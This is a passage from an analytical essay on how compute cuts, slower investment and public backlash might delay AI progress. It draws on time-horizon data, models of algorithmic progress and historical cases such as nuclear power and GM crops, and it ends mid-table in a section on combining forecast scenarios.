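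These dates are rough. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November METR added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

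The new measurements change which milestones a compute slowdown would be expected to delay. If AI reaches one-month tasks in 2027, a slowdown that starts in 2028 would delay only AI's progress to longer tasks. The measurements don't show whether a slowdown would have the predicted effect, because OpenAI's planned slowdown hasn't begun.

The recent acceleration is also a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, which relies on steady growth in both compute and the horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If horizon growth sped up without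 a matching rise in compute growth, the two are less closely linked than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

The time horizon also has problems as a measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Whitfill and colleagues took their growth rates from the years when models crossed that easier range, so their paper may overstate how much extra compute helps on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different ways of analysing the data changed doubling times by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about eight months of progress if horizons double every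 seven months.

Horizons also seem to be much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years at one doubling every seven months. If Naam is right, much of the progress towards automating month-long projects in real companies is still to come, so a compute slowdown from 2028 could delay that progress considerably.

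### Losing nine tenths of research compute

A 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Model considers a much more severe shock, in which an AI company loses 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, and its compute then stays at that level. Progress would be about six times slower than at a company whose compute stops growing, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown would be even larger compared with a company whose compute kept growing as rapidly as it does today.

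Many models of AI progress multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by the efficiency of its current algorithms. This gives misleading results if the company's compute suddenly falls, for example by 90%. If the modeller reduces the accumulated total by 90%, the company's best AI immediately becomes much worse in the model, although the company would still have it. If the modeller leaves the total alone, the model applies each new algorithm's gains to all past training. Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute and then finds a method that makes each unit twice as useful. The calculated total immediately doubles to 200 units, but the company has to train with the new method to benefit from it, and after the cut it can do so at only a tenth of its former speed.

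The analysis therefore treats training as a flow, in which each month's training raises capability by that month's compute multiplied by the efficiency of that month's algorithms. It measures the slowdown by comparing a company that lost compute with one that kept it, at the point where each reaches the same capability. Let N be how many times slower the company that lost compute progresses, f the factor by which its research effort fell, and b how fast ideas get harder to find, so that doubling algorithmic efficiency makes the next improvement 2^b times as hard.

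1. With a tenth of the compute and the same algorithms, the reduced company would progress 10 times more slowly. If it is only N times slower, its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient as the other company's. It has better algorithms at the same capability because it took longer to get there.
2. When compute is constant, capability eventually grows only as fast as algorithms improve. The reduced company's algorithms must therefore also improve N times more slowly.
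3. They improve more slowly because research effort is f times smaller and because further progress from better algorithms is (10/N)^b times harder. So N = f × (10/N)^b.
4. Solving for N gives N = (f × 10^b)^(1/(1+b)).

If ideas don't get harder to find, b is zero and N equals f, so progress slows only as much as research effort does. If they get harder extremely quickly, b is very large and N approaches 10, because better algorithms can't make up for any of the lost training compute. Between these limits, suppose research effort falls fourfold and b is 1. Then N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3, which is close to the analysis's median. The reduced company's algorithms are about 1.6 times as efficient at each level of capability, and it needs about 6.3 years to make the progress that would otherwise have taken one.

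Nothing that opponents or customers have done so far would cut a developer's compute by 90%. The same formula works for smaller losses if the 10 is replaced with the factor by which compute falls. The table keeps b at 1 and assumes, as in the example, that research effort falls by a factor of 4 for each tenfold cut in compute.

| Compute lost for good | Fall in research effort | Time for what would have been a year's progress |
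| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.07-fold | 13 months |
| 20% | 1.14-fold | 14 months |
| 50% | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| 90% | 4-fold | 6.3 years |

Immediately after a 90% cut, progress would be 10 times slower, and it would then recover towards the settled rate as algorithms improved. The analysis assumes the company cuts every use of compute by the same proportion, so a company that protected its most useful experiments might slow down less. The slowdown could also be larger than estimated, because the analysis treats training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. The estimate of how much research depends on experimental compute comes from a poll of AI researchers, so it is partly a matter of opinion.

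### A single loss or slower growth

The table above assumes that compute never grows again. Suppose instead that a share s of capacity disappears once and the rest keeps doubling every D months. The remaining capacity has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to return to its earlier level, which takes

delay = D × log₂(1/(1 − s))

If capacity doubles every ten months, losing 10% of it causes a delay of about 1.5 months. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by about that long, six weeks, in November.

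UBS estimates that construction pauses put 30% of America's 2028 capacity additions at risk, but by this formula even losing all of that capacity permanently would cause only a short delay. The world would lose about 20% of the year's additions. If capacity doubles every ten months, a year's additions make up 56% of the total by the end of the year, so the loss would be about 11% of all capacity and would delay its growth by 1.7 months. Capability should be delayed by no more than that, provided that growth resumes at the old rate and frontier developers don't lose more than their share.

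A lasting fall in growth causes a longer delay. If growth, counted in doublings per year, falls to a fraction g of its old rate, a level of capacity that would have taken t years to reach takes t/g years. The next table compares the two kinds of loss, again assuming that capacity would otherwise double every ten months.

| Size of loss | Delay if developers lose this share of capacity once | Delay to a level due in 2 years if growth falls by this share | Delay to a level due in 5 years if growth falls by this share |
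| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 months | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 30% | 5.1 months | 10 months | 26 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 24 months | 60 months |

Losing half of all AI chips in a single disaster would set developers back ten months. If compute instead grew half as fast from now on, developers would take ten years to reach the level they would otherwise reach in five. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that capability growth is proportional to compute growth, capability milestones would be delayed by the same amount.

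If a state paused construction for seven months, it would probably slow AI progress less than if investors decided that AI will never pay for doubling capacity every ten months. The pause would matter more if it convinced investors that more pauses would follow.

### Does algorithmic progress make compute less important?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has provided some of the strongest evidence that compute matters less than it seems. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than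 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one training run.

Models can improve a lot without better pretraining. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute.

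A training run of 10²⁶ operations is also a small part of a developer's spending. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $140 million, under 2% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

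Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, then uses data on training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing. It estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

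MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. Patel and Han found much lower gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), after training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year.

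| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models with public methods and data | About 1.9-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons of non-Chinese models | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to match an existing capability | 16- to 60-fold |

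MIRI's figure is probably the least useful for predicting how a funding cut would affect the frontier, because matching a capability that others have already demonstrated is easier than creating a new one. Patel and Han's figure may be too low for frontier models, since some methods help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that because of this scale dependence, measured algorithmic progress partly depends on growing compute. In his invented example, a year's new algorithms give roughly a threefold gain if training compute also triples, but only 2.5-fold if it stays the same. He thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress often.

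Compute cuts would still slow AI progress even if algorithms became six times more efficient each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year at the same time, algorithms account for about 54% of the growth in effective compute. If compute growth then halved, total growth would fall by only 23% if algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute. If algorithmic progress is proportional to growth in experimental compute, it would also halve, and total growth would fall by 50%. The fall would still be 50% if algorithms accounted for nearly all progress, because every improvement would still come from experiments on chips. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on how much compute new algorithms require, which can't be determined solely from how fast algorithms have improved.

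### AI that does AI research

AI progress could depend less on outside demand if AI does more of the research itself. A developer whose models can do this research can add research capacity by running more copies of them, even without outside customers.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Newsroom America reports that it might roughly double the speed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight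 hours with the older Opus 4.6. The task was narrow and scored automatically, which suits AI well.

AI doesn't yet seem able to run the whole AI research process. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

Anthropic's faster progress may have another cause. The forum writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability growth roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't keep repeating. If either is right, the speed-up is much weaker evidence that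 AI researchers can replace compute.

How much lost compute AI researchers could replace depends on how research combines labour and compute. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, labour has a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33. Doubling researchers' productivity would then make up for losing about three quarters of the compute for experiments, though it wouldn't replace any compute for training. The AI Futures Model differs most from this once AI does much of the research, which is when automated research would matter most. It then gives experimental compute almost all of the weight, so extra AI researchers would replace very little.

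An extreme possibility is a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules this out by assumption, and the estimates in their extended version are also evidence against it. Doubling the research workforce with fixed compute would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency only about 1.6-fold. If the same chips could then run 1.6 times as many AI researchers, the next gain would be smaller and the process would fade. But this calculation counts only the number of AI researchers. If they also became much better at choosing experiments, each round could produce a larger gain than the last.

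Even a developer whose AI systems do excellent research has to pay for the chips they run on. A developer that owns its chips could switch them from serving customers to doing research and keep making progress for a while with little revenue. One that rents most of its compute, as Anthropic does, would have to keep paying for it or give it up. Automated research would protect such a company from weak demand only if investors were willing to pay those bills while they waited for results.

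## What do past backlashes against technologies show?

Public opposition has helped hold back several valuable technologies for decades, though usually only in some countries. It has worked best where few companies could profit from the technology, or where people had a cheap alternative. Nuclear power is the most useful comparison with AI, because it was a fast-growing commercial industry with government support when its expansion stalled.

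### How nuclear power became expensive

A technology's learning rate is the percentage by which its cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) calculated this rate for reactors in seven countries, using "overnight" construction costs, which exclude interest. The cost of American reactors fell by 23% with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity until the late 1960s, then rose by 94% with each doubling. At those rates, five doublings would cut the cost by almost three quarters, and the next two would return it to about its original level.

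Building times changed just as much. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a research group that looks for historical parallels to AI, attributes the high cost of nuclear power mainly to regulation. Federal regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes when a plant was half built, so builders had to redo finished work. The higher costs discouraged new orders, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, so costs stayed high. If this is right, people who tried to stop reactors from being built also slowed the development of better ones. Lang estimates that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power could now cost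 about a tenth of what it does.

That estimate is probably far too optimistic. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticise the cost data that Lang used. The earliest American reactors were small demonstration plants, so their costs are a poor guide to those of reactors several times their size. Manufacturers sold the next group at a fixed price, often at a loss. Some of the early fall in costs may therefore not have come from learning. But Koomey and his colleagues agree that costs rose in almost every country from the 1970s onwards.

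### Was opposition or economics to blame?

Political pressure on the nuclear industry increased at about the time costs began to rise. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American licensing records, finds a sharp change in regulatory and political scrutiny around 1970. It also finds that plants took 9% longer to get an operating licence when state involvement in licensing was one standard deviation higher. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. High local wages would have affected both, so this is fairly good evidence that opposition raised costs. But 9% is small compared with a threefold increase in building time. Comparisons between states also can't measure the effect of federal rules, which applied everywhere.

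Safety rules don't account for the whole increase in cost either. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided the cost of one common American design into 61 parts and found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A government database from 1988 attributed these costs to new safety rules, but also to rework, poor planning and low morale, some of which the rules had caused. Repeating a design did not make it cheaper, and for three of the four most common designs the first plant cost the least.

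Meanwhile, American utilities stopped needing so many new power plants. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but growth fell to about 3% after that decade's oil crises, according to Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Utilities usually aim to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which especially hurt plants that took a decade to build.

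These problems began before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Orders for new reactors had fallen from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

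Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give the Three Mile Island accident much more weight. They compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and concluded that the country would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. They also found fewer valuable patents on nuclear energy, which suggests that the loss of a market discouraged research. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, but abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. However, the accident coincided with record interest rates and a surplus of American power plants, so the method may attribute their effects to the accident.

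Opposition probably made each reactor slower and more expensive to build, and weak demand gave utilities little reason to pay the higher price. No study has convincingly separated the two effects. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence of how backlash could affect AI if customers were already losing interest than of how backlash alone could affect it.

### Why France kept building

France had anti-nuclear protests too, but it now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government announced a huge building programme, the Messmer Plan, without public or parliamentary debate. A single state-owned utility built standard designs in large numbers, while dozens of American utilities ordered plants that differed from site to site. France also had little oil or gas of its own, whereas American utilities could burn cheap domestic coal. French costs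 still rose, and Koomey and colleagues argue that the official figures leave out about €10 billion. But the increase was much smaller than in the United States.

South Korea also relied on a single utility, which designs, builds and runs its reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that costs there fell continuously. However, the utility supplied the figures, and nobody independent has audited them.

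The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 shows how much the effect of an accident depends on local politics. In a referendum the following year, between 70% and 80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. France continued with nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that growth in the number of working reactors slowed sharply after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. It also found that US politicians who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. This suggests that an accident is most damaging when a rival industry is ready to exploit it. But reactors take years to build, so part of the immediate slowdown must have come from decisions that utilities made before 1986.

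Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting half the country's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in higher operating costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. A rich country can evidently give up a useful technology even at considerable expense.

In the United States, the restraint on nuclear power has lasted more than 40 years, but it is weakening, partly because of AI. Von Hippel (2025) reports that the power company Constellation plans to spend $1.6 billion to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres. New plants are still hard to build. The last two large American reactors opened seven years late and cost about $16.5 billion per gigawatt.

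### Would an accident do the same to AI?

In 2022, Klee predicted that an AI less capable than AGI would cause a widely publicised accident, and that protests and regulation would then delay AGI by decades. He was writing for a competition run by the Future Fund, a charity that put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. Klee argued for 2%, though only "for the sake of this contest", since he doubted anyone could put an exact number on it.

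His examples include a school security system that won't end a lockdown during a shooting, an AI-generated populist who incites a riot, and a drug cartel that uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine. He also thought a military accident could lead governments to treat AI as a weapon, which would make it as slow and expensive to develop as a fighter jet. An event doesn't have to be a catastrophe to provoke a backlash. Nobody died from the meltdown at Three Mile Island, yet about 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York that September.

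Klee is right that forecasts based only on technical trends can miss a delay of 20 years or more. But for backlash to reduce the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%, as he estimates, it would have to prevent nine out of ten of the cases in which AGI would otherwise arrive by then. The history of nuclear power doesn't support an effect nearly that large, since France, South Korea and later China built many reactors after accidents elsewhere.

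Klee also places the turning point of the American industry in 1979, when orders had already been collapsing for five years. AI developers are in a much stronger position, because demand for their products has been growing fast. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images did not stop investors from funding xAI. A deadlier accident could provoke a much stronger reaction, but he gives no reason to think that reaction would nearly always be strong enough.

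He answered the objection that China would simply overtake the West by saying he expected Chinese officials to restrict AI for their own reasons, because they have often sacrificed economic growth to protect their control over society. They might censor AI products or reserve powerful models for the government, but they might still develop those models, which could also strengthen their control.

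### Geoengineering and human challenge trials

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but scientists and campaigners have held it back before anyone could use it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, says it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures are speculative because opponents have prevented many of the experiments that would show whether geoengineering works safely.

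*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) describes two cancelled solar geoengineering projects. Harvard University's SCoPEx team planned to test its equipment over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, protested in a public letter, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The British SPICE project cancelled its test in 2012 after similar protests, but its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 points for SPICE. Harrison, who has taken part in protests against AI, made these guesses after a few hours' research on each case.

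The restraint on geoengineering has eased twice. AI Impacts credits the editor of a climate journal with breaking a taboo on the subject in 2006. The number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in the next two years. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease, which can be much faster than waiting for people to catch it. Researchers began the first Covid-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from not using them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives.

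Ethics committees already had the power to refuse these challenge trials in 2020, so nobody had to campaign against them. American law has required such committees since 1974, after public anger over abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. Committee members have a strong reason to refuse, because they can expect blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives early. The restraint is only partial, though, as researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

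### Genetically modified crops and human cloning

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops succeeded even though companies had a great deal to gain from them. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. No GM crop had caused an accident, but the mad cow epidemic of the 1990s had destroyed many people's trust in officials who said food was safe. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and several governments refused further approvals. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of the halt in approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points.

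The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but European farmers still grow very little GM food, though they feed their animals imported GM soya. In the United States, over 90% of maize and soya is genetically modified. The German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. The opposition changed what Europeans grew and where companies did their research, but the technology kept developing elsewhere.

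Restraint on human reproductive cloning has spread much further. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, yet no one has produced a confirmed human clone there or anywhere else. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists cloning among technologies that countries have not pursued although they might gain from them. But any one country or company would gain little from cloning people, and only slowly. The method was also dangerous. The scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and few parents would have accepted those odds even without a ban.

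### Genetic engineering after its early pause

Opponents failed to stop recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

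The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then went further and in 1976 halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It asked a panel of ordinary residents to study the question. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the halt ended after about seven months. Members of Congress proposed national laws, but none passed. Federal officials began relaxing the research rules in 1978, as the feared accidents had not happened. Americans could buy insulin made with the technique by 1983, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

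The biologists could make the work safer, for example by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Drug companies could also sell the resulting treatments to patients who badly wanted them. Both facts gave politicians a reason to allow the research.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could profit | How visible the activity was | Trigger | What stopped | How far restraint spread | How long it lasted |
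| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and reactor makers | Very visible | Accidents, though American orders fell earlier | Mainly building, which also slowed research | Many democracies, but not France or South Korea | Over 40 years in the US |
| Solar geoengineering | Almost nobody | Outdoor tests are easy to notice | None | Outdoor research | Most countries | Decades, now weakening |
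| Human challenge trials | Vaccine makers, a little | Visible to ethics committees | Past medical abuses | Most trials, but not all | Most countries with such committees | About 50 years |
| GM crops in Europe | Seed companies | Visible in fields and on labels | Mad cow disease, indirectly | Growing, and some research | Most of the EU, but not the Americas | Over 25 years |
| Human cloning | A few clinics | Easy to hide until a birth | Dolly the sheep | Research and use | Nearly worldwide | Nearly 30 years |
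| Recombinant DNA | Drug companies | Hard to see from outside a laboratory | Scientists' own warning | Some research | Several countries | Under a year for the pause |

Opponents held back geoengineering without a triggering event such as a major accident, so one doesn't seem to be necessary. Such an event isn't enough on its own either, since France kept its nuclear power programme after Chernobyl. Restraint spread furthest for technologies that few people could make money from, such as cloning and geoengineering.

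These cases can't show how often backlash succeeds. AI Impacts' researchers found the examples in their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking other people and choosing the promising ones. A list made by looking for successful restraint will contain a lot of it. Five successes could come from ten serious campaigns or from 500, which would mean a success rate of 50% or 1%. Adding well-known failures, such as the one in the table or the Luddites, doesn't tell us how many campaigns there were.

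People easily forget technologies that never arrived, which creates a bias in the other direction. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, bacteria that kill about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and hardly anyone outside medicine noticed. But a technology can also stall without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Without a full list of attempts, nobody can say which bias is larger.

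### Does AI meet the conditions for success?

Korzekwa's main doubt about his own cases is that the people who could have used the technology often couldn't capture its value. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer would have sold roughly the same number of doses. He estimates that the gain someone actually gave up may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. He expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and developers' revenues since then support him. The ease of capturing its value is the largest difference between AI and the cases where restraint spread worldwide.

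GM crops show that opponents can beat companies with a lot to gain if customers lose little by refusing the product. Europeans without GM crops could buy ordinary food at similar prices, and Americans without new reactors got their electricity from coal and gas. Giving up AI would be much more expensive for a company that uses it to write software. But under a limit on more capable models, that company could keep using the ones it already has. Voters might therefore accept a halt to AI progress more readily than a ban on using AI, at least until people abroad had noticeably better models.

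AI training is also much harder to identify than a nuclear plant. Regulators can find large data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips, but as Korzekwa points out, they may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

Restrictions on use would probably slow AI research less than they slowed nuclear engineering. Reactor builders learned mainly by building reactors for customers, whereas an AI developer can train and test new models on its own computers without releasing them. The restrictions would still deprive the developer of revenue that pays for the research. Korzekwa says he is very uncertain how much limits on use would slow the development of dangerous AI.

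Opponents of geoengineering could influence a small group of university scientists who had little money at stake. AI research passed that stage long ago, and many thousands of people have built careers on it. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading work.

Restraint in one country could slow AI elsewhere if other countries depend on its research. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that when regulation crushes a centre of innovation, the work often doesn't move abroad. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, is based on an American one that ran in the 1960s. According to the essay, most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, and AI would be easier to regulate than many people think because it depends on few suppliers. But Chinese developers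 already make competitive AI models, so an American halt would be unlikely to stop progress there.

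## How should forecasters weigh these brakes?

Forecasters can't get a success rate for backlashes from history, so they have to judge how likely a slowdown is. Most published AI forecasts leave that judgement to the reader. Forecasters can list a few possible slowdowns, give each a probability, and average the delays weighted by those probabilities. For a milestone five years away, plausible probabilities give an average delay of about two to fifteen months, with a small chance of a much longer one.

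### What current forecasts include

The AI Futures Model deliberately leaves out slowdowns caused by governments or the public. One of the model's forecasts is when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their forecasts now assume AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible". Their earlier documents had implied an allowance for non-technical delays, but they admit that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had assumed the opposite. To predict when something will actually happen, forecasters need to add any expected delay to these dates.

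In the same update, the model gained a simulation of the leading developer's training run, so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute. The update also adds revenue as one way to judge how close the Automated Coder is, but this method can't distinguish weak demand from weak technology. If customers boycotted AI, the Automated Coder would look further away even if models were improving as fast as before.

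Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment part of the model. Spending on chips and research produces better AI, which automates work and raises output, and some of that output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions and tries to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, so the model doesn't include boycotts, strikes or votes. Users can switch on uncertainty about how much compute automation needs, which tends to reduce investment. They can also make the planner undervalue research, an option Epoch AI added because companies don't capture all the benefits of their research. A user could also use this option to simulate a retreat by investors. Epoch AI mentions rules that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges only as a possible addition to later versions.

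Genewein and colleagues count deliberate slowdown among seven possible bottlenecks. They describe accidents, public opinion and regulation as a connected system, and say one large accident or near miss could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible even if it were still technically possible. They don't give this a probability, and they call the size of the effect an open research question.

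The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Respondents were forecasting when AGI would actually arrive, so their dates should already include any slowdown they expected. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't include how much of the time until AGI respondents attributed to resistance.

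A later survey comes closer to estimating the probability of a political brake. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Such a restriction would delay customers' access, but the developer could still train its next model.

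Prediction markets on the arrival of AGI also cover every cause of delay at once. At the end of 2025, a combined forecast from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Comparing that date with the AI Futures Model's own doesn't isolate the effect of backlash, because the two use different definitions of AGI. A narrower question on Good Judgment Open (2025), another forecasting site, asks how powerful the largest US data centre due for completion by 2030 will be, among those announced as of 18 December 2026. Because the question counts announcements, a huge project could determine the answer and later fail to get a permit.

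No well-known forecaster seems to have published new dates because of the November elections or the market fall. Minevich (2026), in *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI*, predicted an AI slowdown "at least for now", but he didn't say which capabilities would arrive later or by how much. By 24 November, the AI Futures Project had not updated its AI Futures Model forecast since August. Some forecasters have changed their dates for other reasons. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. The AI Futures Project attributed the 2026 change to faster progress in coding and the rapid growth of coding agents, not to public attitudes.

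### Combining scenarios

A forecaster can start with the date a milestone would arrive if the trend continued, then describe a few slowdowns by their probability, their pace relative to the trend and their duration. If a slowdown starts now and ends before the milestone arrives,

arrival time = time at trend pace + (1 − pace) × duration

The following example is illustrative, and its probabilities are not estimates. A milestone is five years away at trend pace.

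| Scenario | Probability | Pace | Duration | Arrival | Added to the average |
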